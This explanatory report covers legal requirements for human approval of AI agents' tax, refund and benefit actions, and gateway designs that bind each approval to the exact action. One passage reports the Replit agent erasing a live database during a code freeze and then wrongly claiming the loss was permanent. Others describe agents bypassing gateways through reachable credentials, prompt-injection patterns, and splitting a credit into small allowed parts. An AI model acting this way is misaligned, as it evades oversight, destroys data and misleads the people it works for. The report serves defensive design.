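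The statute also does not require a careful review. In 2025 the Tax Court considered a penalty against Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) that arose mainly from a disallowed capital loss of $651.2 million. The court's *Computer Sciences Corporation* records that CSC conceded the supervisor had signed four documents in time, over two months. CSC objected that he had not considered whether it had a "reasonable basis" for its tax position, which could be a defence. According to The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written supervisory approval requirement for penalty*, CSC argued that he had not "meaningfully reviewed" the recommendation and that the court should set the approval aside as arbitrary. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Approval, Reasoned Decision Making, and the Limits of APA Review* (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument on four independent grounds.

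An office could therefore satisfy section 6751(b) with a supervisor who approves every agent-drafted penalty in a few seconds. When an approval level also requires evidence, such as facts supporting each condition of the penalty, the office is adding a safeguard that the statute does not require.

### Penalties in the United Kingdom

British tribunals addressed this question by interpreting the word "officer". Section 100(1) of the Taxes Management Act 1970 lets an authorised officer of the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), impose a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties* quotes the provision in its account of *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a dispute over a late company tax return.

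A tax return due on 31 March 2017 arrived on 16 May, after HMRC's computer had already issued a penalty. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) notes that the penalty notice contained the words "I attach" but named no one. Judge Richard Thomas of the First-tier Tribunal held that section 100 required the determination to be made by an HMRC officer who was a "flesh and blood human being" (quoted in PwC's *Penalties for late filing of returns*), so the computer's determination was invalid.

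A year later HMRC lost *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018) in the First-tier Tribunal for a similar reason. The company had failed to file returns for three periods. RPC's *Expion* quotes HMRC's explanation that it could not name a person for individual cases because its computer systems had issued the penalties automatically. The tribunal accepted that HMRC could choose whether to have an officer impose a penalty, but once HMRC had decided to impose one under section 100, an authorised officer had to make the determination. HMRC had no evidence that any officer had done so.

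Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020. HMRC can now do anything that an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. The section expressly covers determining penalties under section 100, the power at issue in *Khan Properties*. It is treated as always having been in force, so it also validates past notices. Taxpayers kept their victories only if a court or tribunal had ruled HMRC's action ineffective before 11 March 2020 and the ruling still stood on that day.

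In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that under section 103 HMRC does not have to prove that an officer authorised a penalty notice, only that the notice came from HMRC. Marano had not filed his 2012–13 return on time, and his penalties included £574,422 that HMRC's system had calculated as a percentage of the tax due. HMRC's evidence was a microfiche record and entries from its own computer system. The Upper Tribunal thought this too weak to prove that any officer had authorised the notices, and would have allowed the appeal but for section 103.

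Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the judgment, was more cautious about AI. She noted that the parties agreed HMRC had no computers that make decisions themselves, and added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". She also said the court was not deciding whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement.

It is unclear how much weight a later court would give the remark about AI, because the outcome did not depend on it. HMRC could argue that "anything capable of being done by an officer" includes forming an opinion about the right amount. A taxpayer could answer that Parliament wanted to protect the notices HMRC's systems were already sending, and that the ministers' explanations at the time were about repetitive administrative work.

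Commentators have asked for clearer legislation. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Artificial intelligence in automated decision making in tax administration* (2024) separates HMRC's mechanical powers from those that need some discretion, including the power to impose penalties. An article in the British magazine Tax Adviser concludes that the law does not properly provide for AI to make discretionary decisions, such as setting the amount of certain penalties.

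An HMRC gateway could therefore let a conventional program issue the fixed £100 penalty for a late return, since Parliament has set the amount and the condition. If an agent proposes a penalty whose size depends on somebody's opinion, the gateway should hold it for an authorised officer. The formula in *Walquist* suggests a similar line for the United States, although the British courts used different wording.

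### Very large refunds

US law also sets an approval level by dollar amount. Section 6405 of the Internal Revenue Code covers refunds and credits of income, estate, gift and certain other taxes above $2 million, or above $5 million for a C corporation (a company that pays income tax in its own right). Before issuing one, the IRS must report the taxpayer's name, the amount, the facts and its decision to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, then wait 30 days.

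The statute gives the committee time to object but no veto. An officer's approval cannot satisfy this rule, so the gateway has to check that the report was sent and that 30 days have passed. For certain quick refunds, which companies can claim when they carry a loss back to an earlier year, payment comes first and the report afterwards. The registry needs a separate entry for these refunds, because an agent that applied the ordinary rule would delay a payment that is meant to be made quickly under the law.

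### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

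Having an employee approve an agent's recommendation may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been fully answerable, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

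An agent that recommends refusing a benefit resembles SCHUFA's score. If officers nearly always follow the recommendation, a court could treat it as the decision, even if an officer approved it. The gateway should therefore show the officer the underlying evidence, make choosing a different outcome as easy as approving, and record the officer's reasons. An approval screen with only "yes" and "send back" would be poor evidence that a person had decided.

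The United Kingdom now allows significant automated decisions more widely, under Articles 22A to 22D, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted for its version of Article 22. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click does not take a decision outside the rules.

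For many British decisions, the person may therefore become involved after the decision is made, when somebody asks for a review. A gateway there has to block an automated decision that lacks a working route to a human reviewer. These changes do not determine what section 103 permits, because data protection law and tax law apply separately.

### High-risk and high-impact systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not require them to approve every output, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

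The Act's list of high-risk uses would cover a benefits agency deciding who qualifies for public benefits or a bank assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The list does not specifically include a tax office's penalties, and according to the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

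US federal agencies have a comparable rule in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Caputo counts 445 high-impact uses among the 3,611 that federal agencies reported for 2025. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the practices, which include a documented assessment of the system's purpose, data and likely effects. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The memorandum directs agencies, so a taxpayer could not necessarily rely on it to overturn a decision.

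The IRS did not meet all of these requirements. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Only one of the five had documented data quality testing, although staff told the watchdog they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

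The missing documents show that the systems stayed in use despite a written duty to stop using non-compliant systems, though their absence does not prove that the systems were inaccurate or harmful. A gateway can enforce that duty more effectively if the registry links each agent to its assessment and the gateway blocks consequential calls when the assessment is missing or out of date.

This works only for systems the office knows it has. *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 126 AI uses in the IRS inventory of June 2025 but found that the inventory left out several AI tools for building criminal cases. The inspector general reported 225 uses for December 2025.

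The watchdog also noticed a warning on the internal web page of the data warehouse that feeds these systems. It advises staff not to use the warehouse's data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. An agent that prepares a refund or penalty should likewise take its figures directly from the ledger, and the gateway can check that it did.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated process raises debts without a real check. From 2015 to 2019, the social security agency compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned every fortnight.

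A hypothetical student earned 26,000 Australian dollars in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at 2,000 dollars each. She claimed benefits only in the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported that she had earned nothing in them. Averaged over the year, her income is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income throughout her time on benefits. The system would then calculate a debt that she did not owe.

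Before Robodebt, staff treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they could not disprove it or did not reply, the agency often based the debt on the average.

In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at more than 1.7 billion dollars. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of that. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

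Adding a person to click "approve" would have achieved little. In the student's case, the division and the tax figure are both correct and the debt follows from them, so an officer who checked the calculation would have found no error. The officer would have needed to ask whether a yearly average can prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. For such a debt, the gateway should require evidence of income for each fortnight and never accept the person's silence instead.

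In *Walquist*, as in Robodebt, a program acted after people failed to reply. But income tax depends on income for the year, and the IRS had an annual record of the unemployment pay that the couple left out, so its data answered the legal question. Robodebt lacked the data to answer the legal question in its cases, and the scheme made the same error hundreds of thousands of times. An office should have a lawyer approve the rule behind any automated debt before it sends the first notice, because checking individual cases cannot fix an unlawful rule.

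### Guidance without legal force

Regulators have begun to publish advice specific to AI agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. It gives detailed guidance on how firms can authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them for human review, according to *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB. MAS also has guidelines on AI risk, in which it urges firms to match their controls to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use.

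Pan warns against requiring approval too widely. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the model's computing. He works for a company that sells software to banks, and the estimate covers only one kind of agent, but it gives an idea of what review can cost. The office can weigh this cost when approval is optional. Where a statute requires a person, the office cannot drop the review because of its cost, but the cost is a reason to design the review well.

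In May 2026, six government agencies jointly issued a guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Like the Singapore framework, it is advice, so departing from either does not in itself break the law. If something goes wrong, though, a regulator or court may ask why an office ignored well-known advice. The registry should therefore record whether each approval requirement comes from a statute, a binding internal policy or guidance. A manager may relax a rule based on guidance after a good trial, but needs legal advice, and possibly new legislation, to relax one based on a statute.

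### What the gateway must demand

The table applies these rules to actions that an agent might propose. Where the law is unsettled, it gives the safer reading.

| Action | Rule | Approval the gateway must demand |
|---|---|---|
| US penalty that needs judgement, such as negligence | Section 6751(b) | An examiner adopts the proposal, and her immediate supervisor or a designated official approves it in writing before the first letter proposing it |
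| US penalty that a fixed formula determines | Exception in section 6751(b), *Walquist* and the 2024 regulations | None at first; after a challenge, an employee considers it and a supervisor approves |
| US refund above $2 million, or $5 million for a C corporation | Section 6405 | Proof that the report reached the Joint Committee and that 30 days have passed, except for certain quick refunds |
| UK penalty with a fixed amount | Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 and *Marano* | No named officer, but a record proving that HMRC issued the notice |
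| UK penalty whose amount depends on opinion | Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act; effect of section 103 on AI undecided | An authorised officer sets the amount |
| EU decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment | A person who examines the evidence and can change the outcome, unless an exception applies |
| The same kind of decision in the UK | Articles 22A to 22D | A working route to human review, with tighter conditions for sensitive data |
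| EU benefit eligibility or individual credit assessment | AI Act, Article 14, from 2 December 2027 | Trained staff who can override and stop the system, in addition to any approval under Article 22 |
| High-impact decision by a US federal agency | Memorandum M-25-21 | A current impact assessment, plus any approval that a statute requires |
| Australian benefit debt from matched income data | Social security law, as applied in Amato's case | An officer confirms evidence of income for each fortnight |

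## How does a gateway make sure that only the approved action runs?

An officer's approval covers one action, based on the facts she saw at the time, but minutes or days can pass before the action runs. Meanwhile, the agent may alter an argument, another program may change the account, or a dropped connection may cause the gateway to send the same payment twice. Approval binding ties the approval to the exact action, evidence and policy version the officer saw, so the gateway can check all three again just before it acts.

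Logging an approval is not enough to ensure that only the approved action runs. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) points out that an entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify the work she approved or the policy in force. The entry also does not make the program read it before acting.

### The protocol

The protocol below combines steps from several designs. It is closest to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on writing approval checks for agents. Each step prevents a particular failure.

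1. The agent proposes a call, giving the tool's name and the arguments. It cannot run the call itself, so a planted instruction produces at most a bad proposal.
2. The gateway fixes the arguments, reads the evidence from the system of record, notes the policy version and computes a digest of all three. The agent then can't obtain approval for one payment and run another.
3. The action waits, and the gateway saves it with a deadline. If no answer comes, the request goes to another officer or stays on hold, and nothing runs.
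4. The officer sees the exact arguments and evidence, and signs the digest. The agent cannot forge her signature or get her approval with a misleading summary alone.
5. Just before acting, the gateway reads the records again and refuses if anything relevant has changed. This prevents a payment on stale evidence.
6. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the action once, with credentials the agent never holds. A retry then can't pay a second refund, and the agent has no second route to the payment system.
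7. The gateway compares the result with what the officer approved and writes a receipt. This exposes any extra change that the approved call set off.

A digest is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a different digest, and finding two requests with the same digest is practically impossible. The gateway must first write the data in one standard form, because the same refund could otherwise have two digests when its fields come in a different order. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a control system for agents in companies, uses a published standard for this and refuses any permission that contains unknown fields.

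In pseudocode, the protocol is:

```
prepare(call):
    request.action   = fix(call.tool, call.arguments)
    request.evidence = read_records(request.action)
    request.policy   = current_policy_version()
    request.key      = payment_key(request.action)
    save(request, status = "waiting")

approve(request, officer):
    show(request)
    return sign(officer, digest(request), expiry, nonce)

execute(request, approval):
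    require valid_signature(approval)
    require may_approve(approval.officer, request)
    require approval.digest == digest(request)
    require now() < approval.expiry
    require read_records(request.action) == request.evidence
    require current_policy_version() == request.policy
    require use_once(approval.nonce)
    run(request.action, gateway_credential, request.key)
    outcome = compare(observed_changes(), request)
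    save_receipt(request, approval, outcome)
```

Each "require" line stops the action if the condition is false or if the gateway cannot check it, so the gateway fails closed. The nonce is a random number that the gateway accepts only once. The expiry limits how long a signed approval stays usable, and the UT Austin slides suggest 15 minutes. This period starts when the officer signs, so a request can wait in her queue for days before then.

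The officer should not have to rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent states its claims in fixed fields, such as the purpose, the target and the expected effect, and the gateway compares them with facts that the server holds. The gateway refuses the action if a claim contradicts those facts and sends it for review if evidence is missing. A matching claim never gives the agent extra authority. The checker gave the specified answer in all 136 test cases, which Zhu and Wang wrote themselves. An office could use the same comparison to warn the officer when the agent's summary does not match the ledger.

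### A refund that changes while it waits

In the hypothetical revenue office, a taxpayer has paid the same 4,000-dollar bill twice and asks for the second payment back. The agent drafts the refund. The gateway finds a 4,000-dollar credit on her account and adds the credit and the bank account on file to the request. An officer approves the refund at 10:00, and it joins a batch that runs at 10:06.

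At 10:05 the program that collects old debts finds that she owes 1,500 dollars from an earlier year and takes that amount from her credit, which tax offices call an offset. When the gateway reads the account again at 10:06, the credit is 2,500 dollars, so it refuses the refund.

Only the comparison with the current records fails. The arguments are the same, the signature is genuine, the approval has not expired, and no person or program has made a mistake. Without that comparison, the office would pay out 1,500 dollars it had already used to settle the debt, and would then have to ask for the money back.

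The gateway stops, records the current figures and prepares a new request that shows the officer the old credit, the offset and the new credit. Her second review may take only a few seconds. The UT Austin slides advise developers to "never silently stretch the old approval". The gateway should therefore not reduce the refund to 2,500 dollars and carry on, even though that is probably the right amount, because nobody has approved that amount.

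The office has to choose which facts the gateway compares. If the gateway compared the whole file, a new note about the taxpayer's phone number would block her refund. If it compared only the balance, it would miss a new bank account or a fraud warning. The registry entry for refunds should list the facts that could change the decision, such as the credit, the two payments, the bank account and any hold on the file.

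An offset could still be made in the short gap between reading the account and paying. He and Yu distinguish three levels of protection. At the strongest, the target system checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. At the next, the gateway checks just before it sends the request, which leaves the gap open. At the weakest, the gateway can only observe the effect afterwards. A ledger can usually offer the strongest level by accepting the refund entry only if the account's version number still matches the one in the request. A bank can't check the office's ledger, so the office should reserve the credit there, where no offset can take it, before instructing the bank.

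Reserving the credit when the agent drafts the refund would avoid most refusals like the one at 10:06. But then any draft, including one that an attacker prompted, would block debt collection until somebody dealt with it.

The designs differ in how they handle a policy change while a request waits. Guarded Commits checks the approval against the policy version in force when the transaction began, which makes the decision easy to reconstruct later. KedgeFlow checks the current version when the gateway uses the permission and again before it sends the request, so an old approval stops working. An office that lowers its refund limit because of a fraud alert will want KedgeFlow's approach. However, every policy change then sends waiting cases back to officers. To limit this, the office should number policy versions separately for each type of action.

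### Recording the approval inside the transaction

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an agent that proposes a change to a program's source code. A reviewer reads the change in one system, but the agent's process holds the credential for merging it into the live code, so the merge can go ahead without her approval. Guarded Commits gives that credential to a separate adapter, which acts only after finding a valid approval in an append-only log. The log also keeps a copy of the evidence the reviewer saw.

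Before it acts, the adapter checks four conditions:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took included the required type of approval. If large refunds go to a senior officer, an approval from the branch for small ones does not count.
2. The approval was made under the policy version and the state of the approval log that the system fixed at the start.
3. The digest of the thing about to run matches the digest in the approval. If the reviewer edited the draft, the log holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may run.
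4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, the reuse passed its own checks and has its own new record.

None of these conditions involves reading the outside system again. In the refund case, all four could still hold at 10:06, so the office would have to add the comparison with the taxpayer's account.

The tests cover parts of the design. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 workflows, some sound and others with an approval that was missing, of the wrong type or limited to some branches. The program that checks the first condition classified all of them correctly. The researchers also converted 271,035 public records of code review, translation and writing assistance into their format. For all 252,386 records with a saved output, replaying reproduced the same digest. This shows that the format can hold realistic records, but not that the adapter withstands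 an attack. The researchers did not compare it with a working approval system.

In one experiment, researchers calculated what would have happened if the system had reused an earlier decision whenever a new case matched an old one exactly. In code review, this would have avoided only 0.9 per cent of reviews. For writing suggestions, it would have avoided 72 per cent, but about 38 per cent of the reused decisions differed from what the person had decided. In translation, an extra rule that skipped review of short, low-risk passages disagreed with the human decision in about 63 per cent of the additional cases it covered.

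An office should not treat approval of one refund as approval of later ones that look the same, since the reviewer may have relied on something outside the recorded fields. Disagreement doesn't prove that the reused decision was wrong, however. The log did show which rule caused the extra disagreement.

Guarded Commits assumes one approver for each action and leaves approval by several people to later work. An office that requires two signatures on a large penalty would have to extend the design.

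### Paying once

If the connection drops after the gateway sends the 4,000 dollars but before the bank replies, the gateway can't determine whether the payment went through. Sending it again may pay the taxpayer twice, and doing nothing may leave her unpaid.

The usual way to stop a retry from repeating an action is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the gateway attaches to the request. If a bank has already seen the key, it returns the first result instead of paying again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the digest of the approval record, so every retry under the same approval carries the same key. This works only if the receiving system recognises idempotency keys.

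KedgeFlow handles the case where the receiving system may not block repeated requests. Each approval creates a single-use allowance, which the gateway marks as used before it obtains the credential to pay. If the reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and does not resend the request. Staff or a separate program then have to check the receiving system to find out what happened. A new signed permission for the same approval uses the same allowance, so reissuing the permission doesn't create a second payment.

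The drawback is that a crash between marking the allowance as used and paying leaves the taxpayer with a used approval and no refund. He and Yu leave repairing such cases to future work. For most refunds, a late payment is easier to correct than a double one, but a benefit claimant may need the money today. The office should therefore list every refund whose outcome is unknown for staff to resolve the same day.

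In the tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances produced exactly one success for each allowance. When 32 calls with the same permission reached the gateway at once, the target changed once, and a retry after a lost reply sent no second request. He and Yu ran these tests on one computer with an imitation target, so the results do not show how a real bank's system would behave. They also gave the gateway a deliberately permissive policy, and it carried out a harmful change with a valid permission.

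Neither design stops two separate approvals for the same refund. If the taxpayer writes twice and two agents each draft a refund, the gateway has two requests and two valid signatures. He and Yu leave this problem to whoever issues the permissions. The pseudocode addresses it by computing the key from business facts, such as the reference number of the duplicate payment. The ledger can then refuse a second refund with the same key, even if it came from a different request.

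### Comparing the result with the approval

An approved call that runs once can still change more than the officer agreed to. Many databases have triggers, which are small programs that run automatically when a record changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The agent's command does so, but a trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved, and the database reports success. The decision letter that some systems mail when an office closes a case is the same kind of effect.

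EffectMatch, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, checks the changes themselves. Let A be the set of changes that the application approved and E the set that the system observed. There are three possible outcomes:

- exact: the observation is complete and E = A
- diverged: the observation is complete and E ≠ A
- indeterminate: the system cannot establish that it saw every change

Later steps may proceed only after an exact outcome. The agent supplies neither A nor E, because otherwise it would be checking its own work.

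With a database, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can save or discard as a whole. It keeps the transaction open, collects every write, including those made by triggers, and compares them with A. If they match, it saves the changes. Otherwise, it discards them all. For the 4,000-dollar refund, A might consist of a refund entry, a matching reduction in the credit and one instruction in the payment queue. If a trigger also cancelled a penalty, EffectMatch would save nothing and the bank would receive no instruction.

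A remote service such as a bank rarely allows this. In that case, EffectMatch restricts the request before sending it and reads the result afterwards. A mismatch blocks later steps, but the payment has already gone out. An office should therefore complete the ledger comparison before it sends any money.

Better reviewers cannot replace this comparison. Zhang and colleagues built 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, but one case in each pair had a hidden extra effect. They gave the information available before execution to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and asked it to approve or withhold each action. It approved eight pairs and withheld 30, so it let eight hidden effects through and blocked 30 harmless actions. Any reviewer with the same information faces the same choice between letting a hidden effect through and blocking a harmless action. Observing the actual changes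 distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

The largest test used 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers replayed each task three times: once unaltered, once with a write missing and once with a write repeated. They compared EffectMatch with ordinary execution and with a simple safeguard that discards all changes if any tool reports an error.

| Result over 618 runs | Ordinary execution | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
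|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved, no fault added | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved, one write missing | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved, one write repeated | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The simple safeguard lost 21 correct results because their runs had recovered from an error. Many of the added faults did not change the final records, and EffectMatch kept the results from runs with these faults too.

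The comparison favors EffectMatch because the researchers used the saved result of a correct run as the approval for each of these 206 tasks, which guaranteed that the approved changes were correct. An office would have to write down the expected changes beforehand, which is the difficult part. In a separate test on twelve tasks, the researchers wrote the expected changes from the request and the business rules. In that test, EffectMatch saved all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones.

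The researchers also tested EffectMatch with live agents in 108 runs, half of which used the check. Every run reached the correct result, so the runs show that the check can work alongside a live agent, but there were no real mistakes for it to catch. Three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch did not save their correct results until the researchers fixed the way a run ended.

The researchers removed one protection at a time. When they stopped tying the approval to the particular result that EffectMatch had checked, a file marking the invoice as cancelled replaced the approved file marking it as paid in all 20 runs. When they allowed an approval to be used more than once, a replayed request produced a second effect in all 20 runs.

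The checks take far less time than an officer's review. EffectMatch added about one millisecond to a typical simulated task. In a separate database test, checking that every route for changes had been observed raised the total time from about 13 to 29 milliseconds.

A person still has to step in if the program crashes after saving a change but before recording the verdict. The researchers stopped the program at this point in 90 runs. The saved changes were correct, but EffectMatch blocked all later steps until someone reconciled the records.

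The receipt should let an auditor repeat the comparison without asking the agent. It needs the digest of the request, the officer's identity, the results of the final checks, the bank's payment reference, and the expected and observed changes.

### Closing the other routes

The protocol works only if the gateway is the only route to the payment system. In July 2025, according to the UT Austin slides, an agent on the software development platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, deleting records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes, but one credential opened both the development database and the live one. Afterward, the agent wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be undone, but restoring the data worked.

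To close such routes, an office can issue the adapter a short-lived credential that works for only one transaction and one version of the action, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest. It can also block the agent's network access to the payment system, or run the agent in an isolated environment that contains no credentials. The same researchers warn that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands where an agent can reach the user's own credentials, so the agent could bypass the adapter.

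The Command Gate theorem, from *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, assumes that every action passes through a correct checker with no language model inside. Under that assumption, the agent cannot cause a denied or unlisted action. If an overlooked password lets the agent bypass the checker, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is also narrower than "only the approved action runs". A gate with a bad policy will enforce that policy. The theorem applies to one decision at a time, so paying the same permitted refund twice would not violate it. Neither would making the 10:06 payment based on the 10:00 balance. For the theorem to cover these cases, the office has to add a fresh balance reading and a one-use rule to the checker.

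In the same design, the parser, policy engine, adapters and audit log must not use language models, because an error in any of these components could defeat the gate. The design has targets of under 50 milliseconds for a typical decision and under 5 per cent wrongly blocked actions, but no reported measurements.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measure a working system in *AEGIS*. Aegis is open-source software that modifies an agent's existing programming library so each tool call goes to a gateway first. The gateway extracts all the text in the arguments, including text in nested fields, and searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks. These include database commands hidden in a query, attempts to read password files and phrases common in prompt injection. It then applies the organisation's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

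Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test collection. It also flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. All six were ordinary database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. These times exclude any wait for human review.

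Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from known techniques that the patterns also target, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. They acknowledge that the system may miss new variants. Pattern matching is also better at catching hostile code than wrong decisions. A request to pay 4,000 dollars to the wrong taxpayer contains no suspicious text, so only the office's own rules could stop it.

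When Aegis holds a call, the agent stops completely, and the reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons the call was flagged as suspicious. The request times out after five minutes, which is enough for an engineer watching a screen but may be too short for an officer with a queue of requests. Aegis signs each log entry and includes the digest of the previous one, so a later alteration breaks the chain and an auditor can detect it. But Aegis checks only calls that go through the modified library, and Yuan and colleagues say it does not defend against a program that contacts the tool directly.

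### What products provide

Commercial tools cover different parts of the protocol, and an office usually has to add the rest.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how its software kit for building agents pauses before a sensitive action. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the run stops and returns the pending call with a saved state. The application approves or rejects the call and resumes the same run, days later if necessary. This handles the waiting step well, but the developer still has to decide who may approve calls and has to recheck the account before payment. The sample code approves every pending call in a loop, so if an office copied it unchanged, no person would review the calls.

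OpenAI also warns that its general checks on an agent's input and output do not cover every step, and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. For security work, it recommends blocking the action if a review times out.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow service that can hold a task for months without keeping the agent running. In the main example, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. A second example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

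The expense example also shows how small omissions can undo the protection. It checks the claim before the wait but not afterwards, so it could pay on week-old evidence. It also processes the expense without testing whether an approval arrived. A later example on the same page includes this test and stops if the wait has expired. If an expired wait returns nothing, as the code in the later example implies, a developer who copied only the first example would pay expenses that nobody had approved.

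Amazon's AgentCore puts a policy check in a gateway outside the agent's code. In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, the developer writes a rule that permits refunds under $1,000. The gateway then allows a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 one. It denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. For simplicity, the tutorial turns off the check on who is calling the gateway, but it tells developers to turn it on in production.

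The rule can permit or deny the 2,000-dollar refund, but it does not send it to an officer. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can use only the caller's identity and the tool's inputs, so it can't look up the credit on the account or find an approval. The refund tool in the tutorial takes only an amount, so the rule can't be used to check whose refund it is. The office could add an approval number to the inputs, but the refund program would have to look up the approval and compare the digest itself.

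Exact wording matters in such rules. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example that should let a user, John, pay refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500. This mistake is harmless because it only blocks refunds of exactly $500, but the opposite mistake would allow a payment exactly at the limit that should be refused. Staff should test each rule just below, at and just above its threshold.

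Other products strengthen the signature. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that Hypr's AgentPass keeps the tool credentials in a gateway and asks a supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. A passkey is a login credential that a person's device or security key uses to sign with a secret key, so an agent that has stolen a password still can't approve its own request. Under Proof's x401 system, a hardware-protected key signs evidence that links a person's verified identity to the terms they approved. The service that receives the request can check this evidence itself, which is useful when the agent's owner and the service belong to different organisations.

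IBM describes a similar arrangement with Auth0, an identity company, and Yubico, which makes security keys. The approver receives the request through a separate channel, with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and approves it by touching her key. The separate channel matters because an agent that controlled the approval screen could show her one transfer and submit another.

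These descriptions come from the companies that sell the products and include no test results. A touch on a key proves that somebody holding it was present. It proves what that person agreed to only if the key signs data that includes the digest of the action, and the system that shows them the details computes the digest from those same details. An office should ask a supplier to demonstrate this by changing one digit of the amount after approval and showing that the payment fails.

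## Can permitted actions add up to one that needed approval?

An agent can break an office's rules through a series of calls that are each allowed. Suppose the office lets an agent credit a taxpayer up to 500 dollars without approval, and the agent issues six credits of 450 dollars to the same person. The gateway allows each credit because it is below the limit. The taxpayer receives 2,700 dollars, and no officer has seen any of the credits. Approval binding doesn't help, because none of the credits required approval.

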